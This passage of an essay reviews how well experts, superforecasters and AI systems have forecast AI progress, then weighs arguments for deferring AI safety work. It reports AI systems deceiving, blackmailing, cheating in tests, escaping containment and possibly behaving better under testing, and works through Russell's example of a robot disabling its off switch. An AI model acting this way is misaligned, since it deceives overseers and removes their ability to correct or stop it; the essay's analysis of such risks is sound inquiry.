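The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", so anyone who forecast 10% can expect a good Brier score. If it resolves "yes", their score will be (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible.

LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The prize rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022) require that a recognised outlet publish the solution, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians around the world accept it. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the two years would end in September 2028. For the Poincaré conjecture, the award came more than seven years after publication.

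| Deadline | Experts' median forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A panelist who thought AI had no chance of solving such a problem will therefore get an excellent score for 2027, although AI solved two of them in 2026. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had read the rules. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Hassabis's remark influenced his forecast most, and he thought other panelists had given it too little weight. If the official answers are no, yes and yes, Mayland's average score will be 0.13 and the median forecasts will average 0.27, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered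 50% every time.

The waiting period explains only some of the low forecasts. It matters much less for 2040, because a solution published by about 2032 would probably qualify by then even if the delay were as long as it was for Poincaré. The experts still gave "no" a 40% chance. AI researchers also underestimated AI when asked about solving a problem rather than winning the prize. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

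In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, on isinlor's 2020 question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*. That was a good forecast of who would solve it, but the forecast date on a separate question was 2031. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035, though only 17 people had answered it. It requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician guided might never count.

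The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November surprised forecasters again, even though they had already seen the Navier–Stokes proof. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that in July Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the proof appeared it predicted one around 2035. He adds that many users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Within a week of the proof, the chance that a betting market gave to someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz calls an overreaction.

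A single surprise doesn't prove that a 10% forecast was wrong. Misses that keep falling on the same side are better evidence.

### Test scores and the past 18 months

The Forecasting Research Institute has found that experts underestimated AI progress on several tests. In November and December 2025, its LEAP survey asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute wrote up the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. That was only 5 problems out of 15, and a reader commented that earlier models had together solved 3 of them, so the advance was smaller than it looked. But in an earlier institute study, both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress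 on three other tests, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions and understanding long texts.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to LEAP's panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected it to be too slow. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

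Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he forecast that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for the mistake. He had assumed that AI progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly return to its old pace. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores on a hard test therefore tend to rise slowly at first and then quickly.

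His comparison has weaknesses. He chose the questions himself, some of his own forecasts were informal, and he had taken a side in the debate he was scoring. The timing also favours his conclusion, because many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. In October, a forecast could already have proved too low, but one that looked too high still had two months to come true.

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's test scores for the end of 2025. Most had followed AI closely, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low by 20 percentage points on a test of computer hacking and by about 13 on a test of simple office tasks, but too high by 7 on a well-known programming test. People who follow AI closely can evidently forecast its test scores a year ahead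 quite well. Respondents who expected human-level AI soonest did no better than the rest.

The same people did less well at forecasting dangerous AI abilities. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that the company would raise this rating to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that AI could give useful help to people with only basic training.

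AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher than Todd on company leaders. The website grades prominent predictions by their exact deadlines. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Todd's more generous rule would excuse a forecast that came true a year late. A year's delay hardly matters to someone deciding whether AI will have an ability this decade, but it matters a great deal to an investor or a patient.

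### Hinton and the radiologists

The fourth miss on the website's list is the most famous forecast about AI in medicine. In autumn 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both deadlines have passed.

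Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had more than 400 in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. By then the FDA had cleared hundreds of AI tools for reading scans, so a lack of software does not explain the continued hiring.

Hinton's forecast made one claim about AI's ability and another about jobs. The claim about ability was too early, but AI has moved in the direction he predicted. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist with AI could do most of the reading that normally takes two. The claim about jobs doesn't follow from this, because radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures, supervise examinations and teach. A Vancouver study published in 2013 found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. By the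 bottleneck formula, even instant and perfect reading would let a radiologist do only 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times, as much work. Doctors also order more scans as scans become quicker and more useful, which can use up the time saved.

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Fortunately, hospitals ignored his advice to stop training radiologists. A radiologist in the United States trains for about five years after medical school, so if programmes had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the country would have lost roughly a thousand new radiologists a year from about 2022, when no AI system could replace them. Anyone acting on a forecast therefore also has to ask what happens if it is wrong and whether the decision can be reversed.

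### Watson for Oncology and the drug companies

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM then worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, on Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for patients. In 2017 IBM expected that by the end of the year the system would cover cancers that made up 80% of the world's cases.

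Covering a cancer only meant that the program would give a recommendation for it. Researchers usually tested the quality of the advice by measuring how often it matched doctors' choices. At a hospital in India, the program agreed with doctors in 93% of breast cancer cases. In a Chinese study, it agreed with them in 96% of ovarian cancer cases but only 12% of stomach cancer cases, partly because Chinese and American doctors treat stomach cancer differently. Agreement rates don't measure whether patients lived longer. A program that always agreed with doctors would add nothing, and when it disagreed, someone still had to find out which was right.

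In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by the company's cancer treatment program, Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, the errors arose because the program had learned from a small number of invented patients and the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital. In one test case, it suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for an invented lung cancer patient who was already bleeding heavily. The hospital said nobody had come to harm. A separate IBM project with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had by then cost $62 million and ended without reaching routine use. IBM stopped selling Watson for Oncology and in 2022 sold much of its health business.

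Radiology AI could do only part of a radiologist's job, though a useful part. Watson could not do its main task well enough, and no change in how hospitals work would have fixed that. Today's models are far more capable, so Watson's failure is weak evidence about whether AI can now give good medical advice. It is still a warning about evidence, because IBM could report how many cancers Watson covered, how many hospitals used it and its rate of agreement without anyone knowing whether patients benefited.

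AI drug companies have also missed dates. In its early years, Recursion set out to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases by 2025, but by the end of that year no regulator had approved any of its drugs. Isomorphic Labs has also delayed its first human trial by a year. Such dates are partly ambitious goals meant to attract money and staff, but anyone who had used Recursion's date to predict when patients would get new treatments would have been years too early.

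### Impacts that came faster than expected

AI revenue exceeded forecasts, which suggests that AI's impact doesn't always lag behind them. The table combines results from Epoch AI's analysis and Todd's comparison.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
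| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Impact on national output and jobs by late 2026 | No large effect | No large effect |

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, also underestimated revenue. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the leading AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd thinks the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may fall below his median forecast of $225 billion but still within the range he gave.

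Whether a forecast fails seems to depend more on how many other people have to act than on whether it predicts ability or impact. A company can start paying for an AI model on the day of its release. AI could have replaced radiologists only if it had also taken over the rest of their work and if hospitals, insurers and courts had accepted it. A new drug needs biologists to understand the disease, patients to join trials and a regulator to approve the results. Forecasts that leave out more of these steps are more likely to be too early.

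### AI systems as forecasters

People expected AI to be slow to learn forecasting itself. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* described a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two.

Cowen was right. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. A year earlier, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had thought language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.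 He changed his mind in August, though by then he was working with a company that builds AI forecasters.

The label "AI forecaster" covers systems of very different quality. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, built on a general-purpose Claude model, came 33rd in the platform's spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. A specialised system from de Neufville's company came third. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, their lead had been 20 points. But the professionals beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points, and the four best individual forecasters were all people.

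These contests consist mostly of questions whose answers are known within months. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well it handles other kinds. His first example is conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Many forecasts about AI and medicine are conditional, and many are also about the distant future.

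AI can also be badly overconfident. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later identified its biggest mistake as not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

### How much weight each group deserves

The fairest comparison of experts and superforecasters comes from a tournament that began in 2022, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and educated members of the public did far worse. The institute's *What did forecasters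 get right and wrong* adds that individual experts and superforecasters did no better than simple algorithms. A sensible starting point is therefore the recent trend or the usual success rate, which is about 8% for a drug entering human trials.

Company leaders and people who follow AI closely deserve more weight than superforecasters on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, with some allowance for their dates slipping. Large surveys of AI researchers deserve less weight than their size suggests, since the median answer on hard mathematics was 28 years too late. None of this shows that company leaders are reliable on medicine. Todd's rule comes from short-range forecasts about AI, so it would be a mistake to use it to turn "ten years" for the end of disease into "ten to thirty".

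Superforecasters may do better at predicting how fast people adopt AI. Mayland thinks AI gains abilities faster than people put them to use. He expects driverless cars to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expects 7.3%. His forecast is low because companies have to satisfy regulators city by city. The actual share will be one of the first direct tests of whether caution about adoption is justified.

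EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four prediction platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. This overall record is little help in judging a forecast on a question that only 17 people have answered. AI forecasters are already worth consulting on short-range questions, such as whether a particular trial will succeed, but nobody has yet tested them over decades.

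Any of these judgments could change, because the forecasts people remember are an unusual sample. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately picks the loudest predictions. Hinton's is famous because it was vivid and wrong, and hardly anyone repeats the quieter forecasts of 2016 that AI would help radiologists without replacing them. Surprises in the other direction, such as the Riemann proof, are equally memorable. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that computer scientists who once named the Millennium problems as the sign that would change their minds have been slow to admit it, and that some simply move on to the next thing AI hasn't done. Writing down the event and the deadline beforehand makes it harder to change the test afterward.

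Medicine offers the least evidence of how forecasts turn out, because most promises about AI-designed drugs date from the past ten years, less time than an average drug takes to get from the laboratory to a pharmacy. Hassabis's revised date for Isomorphic's first human trial is the end of 2026. LEAP's first forecast of sales from AI-discovered drugs is for 2027. Amodei expects cures for most major diseases within a ten-year period that ends in 2036.

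## Arguments for and against leaving AI's risks to future technology

AI has recently gained abilities sooner than most forecasters expected, which leaves less time to prepare for their risks. Several well-known researchers have nevertheless argued that this preparation can wait. They give different reasons, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

### It is too early to start

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument in early 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016)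 quotes him using the comparison again a year later. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he adds that nobody has even landed on Mars yet.

Ng claimed that dangerous AI is centuries away and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. The second claim is harder to answer, because an engineer can't fix a fault in a machine that nobody has designed. The economist Robin Hanson defended a similar view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, and thought they would have had nothing to study. He also worried that if people raise the alarm too early, the public will learn to ignore it before the danger is real.

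Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Russell also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, since nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily on more capable AI. He compares these companies to people who plan to move humanity to Mars without asking what anyone will breathe there. TIME retells another of his comparisons, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

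Russell's rule is a subtraction:

latest safe start = date the danger arrives − years of preparation needed.

If preparation takes 15 years, work on a danger that arrives in 2100 can wait until 2085, but work on one that arrives in 2040 should have started in 2025. Nobody knows how long preparation will take, and Russell regards this as a reason to start early. His argument doesn't depend on AI arriving soon. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of Russell's book, Hanson quotes Russell's estimate of about eighty years, which was later than most AI researchers expected.

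The asteroid comparison also has a weakness, because astronomers can calculate an orbit, but in 2015 nobody knew what dangerous AI would look like. Ng therefore had some reason to doubt that early work would help. Both of his claims are now harder to defend. Even LEAP's experts, who now look too cautious, think general AI will probably arrive this century, and researchers have real systems to study, some of which have deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. Ng later called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in a statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, but that claim is about the size of the risk and needs different evidence from a claim about timing.

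### Engineers will make AI safe as they build it

In June 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one (Fortune, 2023). In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that nobody will switch on a superintelligent system without testing it either. Engineers made jets safe through decades of careful adjustment, and he expects them to make AI safe the same way.

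In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. But he thinks today's language models are the wrong design, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him saying that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. If he is right, much of the present safety research is about a kind of machine that nobody will use. He would build fixed objectives into a system so that it cannot produce any output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks choosing those guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. That comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because people find loopholes in laws before legislators close them.

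The history of jets partly supports him. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. The authorities grounded the fleet, and engineers put a Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate thousands of flights until the metal cracked. Designers of later aircraft used the findings. Passengers' risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

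However, TIME's editors pointed out in a note added to the interview that thousands of passengers died while the industry learned. The Comet's makers had also tested its cabin before selling it, but they used a section that earlier high-pressure tests had strengthened, so it lasted much longer than an ordinary cabin would. They found the mistake only because aircraft crashed, and they could correct it because a crash kills a limited number of people and leaves others able to investigate.

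Some failures would not allow a second try. If an attacker released an engineered virus, or an AI system that resisted correction copied itself onto computers its developers couldn't reach, there might be no way to stop the harm as airlines can by grounding a faulty fleet. LeCun could answer that developers will find the faults in small, weak systems first. This works if strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones and behave the same in tests as in use. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system might be able to tell when engineers are testing it, and it might then behave better than usual.

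His timeline is another difficulty. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a conference session, reports that he compared the risk of human-level AI to that of air travel and thought such AI possible within five to ten years. That timeline would not leave decades to adjust before such systems were widely used.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more broadly that the "culture of safety" in advanced societies will deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people looking for ways that things could fail, so it can't be a reason for them to stop looking. He adds that accidents can destroy a technology's benefits. After Chernobyl, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate. A serious AI accident could set back medical uses unrelated to the accident.

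### Later generations will be better equipped

Hanson has made this argument most fully, in the interview with AI Impacts and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He argues that people usually control a system by learning in detail how it works, and that they will know much more about advanced AI once it exists. Money invested now will also pay for more research later than it would if spent today. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $130 million in a century.

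The philosopher Toby Ord, who takes the risk from AI seriously, agreed with part of this in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He called the problem nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see which research will help. Someone might spend ten years on the wrong risk, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

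But Ord also gave reasons to start early. Training people, raising money and choosing a direction are useful for longer if they come first, and they remain useful even if the details of the threat change. He estimated that an hour spent early on recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also needs an early start because its steps have to be done in order.

Suppose that making AI safe takes five steps of two years each, and that each step depends on the one before. Work that starts in 2026 would end in 2036, but waiting until 2031 to start would delay the end to 2041. A fund that earns 5% a year would grow by only 28% during the five-year wait, and even a hundred times as much money wouldn't help unless it could shorten the steps. Ord was less certain of this reason for starting early than of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested that such work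 needs a head start of a couple of years at most, and nobody has measured how long the necessary sequence of steps is for AI safety.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on when human-level AI will arrive. In 2019 Hanson thought it was at least a century away, and his argument about investment is very strong over that long a period. Ord relied on surveys that put it 25 to 35 years away, and twelve of those years have passed. Since forecasters now see a substantial chance of it arriving within five years, Ord's reasoning supports direct research on the problem today. Those who would still wait are mostly counting on AI itself to do the research much faster than people can.

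### Warning signs will come in time

Hanson also expects to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late. He points out that most innovation consists of many small improvements. If AI develops in the same way, several companies will have systems of similar ability, and faults will appear while the systems are still weak. In his example, a taxi firm uses an AI that schedules its cars, and would soon notice and replace it if it stopped sending them to the right places. Hanson accepts that people would have to prepare early for a single system that leapt far ahead of the others without warning, but he thinks such a leap is unlikely.

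So far he has been largely right about how AI would progress. It has improved in fairly regular steps, and leading companies have similar models. But regular progress can still be very fast. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's recent trend, it grows about tenfold in a year. If a government took two years to pass a law after the first warning, the law would apply to systems that could complete tasks about 100 times as long as those possible when the warning came.

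In September 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that, as he remembers it, he and his colleagues, even the most sceptical, would have agreed twenty years ago that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals and solved major mathematical problems. He thinks all this has now happened. He calls his view the sceptical position of 2006, updated for the news, and expresses it as a long written scream, but he doesn't say what anyone should do.

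His list is a recollection, so nobody can check how common this view was or exactly what people would have counted as a sign. The signs also differ in what they show. A proof about fluid flow is evidence of great ability but doesn't suggest that the system would harm anyone, while an agent that escapes its developers' containment is much closer to the danger itself. His account is still a serious problem for anyone who plans to wait for signs, because he finds that people who see one tend to ask for another.

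A warning sign is more useful if people decide beforehand what they will do when it appears. OpenAI and Anthropic had written down which safeguards they would add if a model might help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 each company decided that it could no longer rule this out, and released its models with added safeguards, including filters on what they would answer. Governments have mostly asked for information and risk management. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, and a California law signed in 2025 require the largest developers to explain how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents.

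The response in autumn 2026 was more mixed. Amodei called for a slower pace the same month Aaronson's essay appeared, but the compulsory outside testing he wants is still a proposal. So the signs led people to act, but the companies that build AI still decide most of what happens next. Their plans were firmest where they had written down in advance what would trigger them.

### Intelligence brings no wish for power

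Jeff Hawkins, whose theory of the neocortex is one basis for brain-inspired AI, thinks there is no real danger of AI turning against people. In *A Thousand Brains*, he compares intelligence to a map, which can show the way to a place but has no goals of its own. He argues that the drives to survive, compete and reproduce come from older parts of the brain, so a machine modelled on the neocortex would not have them. In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that this machine would understand the world without caring whether it lived.

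Others have reached the same view for different reasons. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* argues that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct or impulse to dominate. LeCun told TIME that orangutans are clever but don't try to rule one another, because they don't live in hierarchical groups.

In the podcast, Hawkins calls AI a dangerous technology that people could misuse, and says that society should regulate it. His greatest worry is anything that can copy itself without human help, such as an engineered virus. He thinks machines could not do this until people can build a factory that builds more factories, which he expects to be at least a century away. But a program can copy itself without a factory if it can get access to enough computers, so his timeline is less reassuring about software than about robots.

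Russell answers the main argument by pointing out that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running. For example, if a robot scores 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for failing, a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first lowers its expected score, which gives it a reason to resist.

| What the robot does | Chance of finishing |
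|---|---|
| Leaves the off switch alone | 90% |
| Disables the switch, at a small cost in time | 99% |

A robot designed only to get the highest expected score will disable its off switch, whether its task is to fetch coffee or cure cancer. It has the same reason to acquire money, computers and influence. Designers could deduct points for touching the switch, but the robot might then score higher by persuading its owner not to press it, so the designers would have to anticipate that too.

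In his book, Hawkins replies that this danger requires two unlikely things: a machine that accepts its first instruction and ignores all later ones, and a machine that controls enough resources to stop people from intervening. Nobody would design the first on purpose, but the robot above ignores later instructions without being designed to, because obeying them would lower its score. Control of resources is also less far-fetched if companies run millions of copies of an AI and let it manage money and computers.

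Hawkins is right that knowledge alone does not give a machine motives, and this would be a good reason to feel safe with an AI that only answered questions about the world. But people want AI that acts, so someone has to give it goals, and Hawkins accepts that machines will need them. His book also describes how the human neocortex can override the older brain that supplies our drives, and encourages people to use this ability. A machine of the same design might override the drives its makers installed.

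The robot example describes a system that pursues a single fixed score, whereas developers train today's models on many kinds of behaviour, including obedience. The example shows that a system may have a reason to keep control, but not how strong that reason is or how often a real system will act on it. The cases of blackmail and escape from containment suggest that this is more than a theoretical possibility, but they don't show how likely a disaster is.

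### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument about timing is older than modern AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known sentence, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

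*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology is hard to control later. As it spreads, people and institutions adapt to it, and some gain an interest in keeping it as it is. This has already begun with AI, since programmers, investors and hospitals would lose something if a government restricted the leading models they rely on.

Ng's argument describes the first half of the dilemma and Russell's reply the second, so the dilemma doesn't settle which of them is right. Collingridge advised making reversible decisions. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite the dilemma and ignore his remedies. The remedies include keeping several technical options open, and preferring systems made of many small units to a few very large ones. For example, a hospital that buys AI to read scans keeps its options open if it continues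 to train radiologists. Collingridge's advice also counts against strict early rules that would be hard to change if they turned out to address the wrong danger.

### Four earlier cases

In the 1920s the American chemist Thomas Midgley helped develop two products that people later had to get rid of, one quickly and the other very slowly.

The first was **leaded petrol**, which went on sale in the United States in 1923 and stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Doctors warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. For the next forty years, the companies that sold leaded petrol paid for most of the research on its safety. US regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to cut other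 pollution. The US banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The average amount of lead in American children's blood has fallen by more than 90%, but the change came too late for several generations of children, because lead permanently damages a growing brain.

Midgley also developed CFCs, a family of **ozone-destroying chemicals** that replaced the poisonous gases in refrigerators from around 1930. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals. Rich countries had almost stopped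 making CFCs by 1996, and the rest of the world by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. The main replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

Aviation became safe because people repeatedly corrected its faults, as they did with the Comet. Investigators usually find the wreckage and flight recorders and publish the cause, and regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of the same type. An airline that ignored those orders would lose its licence and its passengers.

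Carbon removal is the closest parallel to leaving AI's risks to future technology, because climate plans have relied on it before it existed on the necessary scale. In 2018 the United Nations' climate panel reported that every pathway that kept warming to about 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, removed between 100 billion and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century. By 2024, new methods such as machines that filter the air were removing about 1.3 million tonnes a year, less than the world emits from fossil fuels in 20 minutes. Planting trees removes far more, but land is limited and forests can burn. The new methods may still grow, as solar power did after a slow start. In the meantime, a plan that assumes large removals after 2050 makes higher emissions today look acceptable, and those emissions can't be cut retroactively if the removals don't happen.

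### How AI's risks compare

In the two cases that went best, people could see the harm, a substitute was available, and somebody with power over the makers had a duty to act. Leaded petrol had a substitute from the start, since engineers knew that alcohol also prevents knocking, but the harm was hard to see and nobody forced the companies to change. Fixing a problem late does much less harm if the damage can be undone. The table applies these conditions to the four cases and to the three main kinds of AI risk.

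| Case | Was or is the harm visible? | Can people undo the damage? | Is there a ready substitute? | Does someone have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Yes, at once | No, but each crash is limited | Yes, better designs | Yes, makers, airlines and regulators |
| Ozone | Yes, from 1985 | Mostly, over about 80 years | Yes, by the late 1980s | Yes, governments under a treaty |
| Leaded petrol | Barely, for 50 years | Not in people already harmed | Yes, from the start | Not until the 1970s |
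| Carbon removal | Yes, but it builds up slowly | Only in part | Not on the scale needed | Hardly anyone |
| AI misuse | Often only after an attack | Depends on the attack | In part | Developers to some extent |
| AI accidents | Usually | Often | Usually | Often, under existing law |
| Loss of control over AI | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Not yet | Developers, but few can force them |

Accidents are the AI risk that people can most safely correct as they go. If software misreads a scan, a doctor may catch the mistake, the hospital can return to the old method, and courts can make somebody pay. But some accidents could be harder to notice than an air crash, as the harm from leaded petrol was. A model that gave slightly bad medical advice to 100 million people might do great harm without any single case looking unusual. To detect that harm, someone would have to compare large groups of patients,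 as the Swedish breast-screening trial did.

Misuse varies more in how well its harm can be fixed afterward. A company can restore a hacked network from backups, and developers can block an account or add a filter once they learn how an attacker used their model, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In 2023 LeCun defended Meta's decision to give its models away by saying that nobody had yet seen them used on a large scale for cyberattacks or to design lethal pathogens. That was reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but weak evidence about later ones, which can do much more. The first visible harm from a biological attack could be an epidemic, and the attacker is unlikely to care about a duty to prevent it.

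Loss of control fits the conditions worst. If a system deceives its developers, they may not see the harm until it is large, and if the system can stop them from correcting it, they can't undo the damage. The escapes from containment are useful because people could see them and still respond, whereas later failures of this kind might be hidden.

A substitute for today's AI systems may be on its way. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, is among the most prominent people warning that AI could deceive people and try to preserve itself. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution, which his nonprofit, LawZero, is developing. LeCun has his own proposal for systems that are safe by construction. Neither man has yet built a system that companies could use in place of their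 present models. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold can replace general AI for only part of the work in science and medicine.

It is also unclear who would have to act. Hanson suggests that owners of AI systems should carry liability insurance, as car owners do, to cover any harm their systems cause to others. This is a sensible way to deal with accidents, because an insurer would charge careless owners more. It works less well for a disaster so large that neither the insurer nor the developer could pay for most of the damage, because both would have too little reason to prevent it.

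## Whether AI can do the safety research in time

In the most detailed plan for having AI do the safety research, each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. The plan starts with AI weak enough for people to check, which is meant to meet Good's condition that the machine must be docile before it can help.

### The plan, step by step

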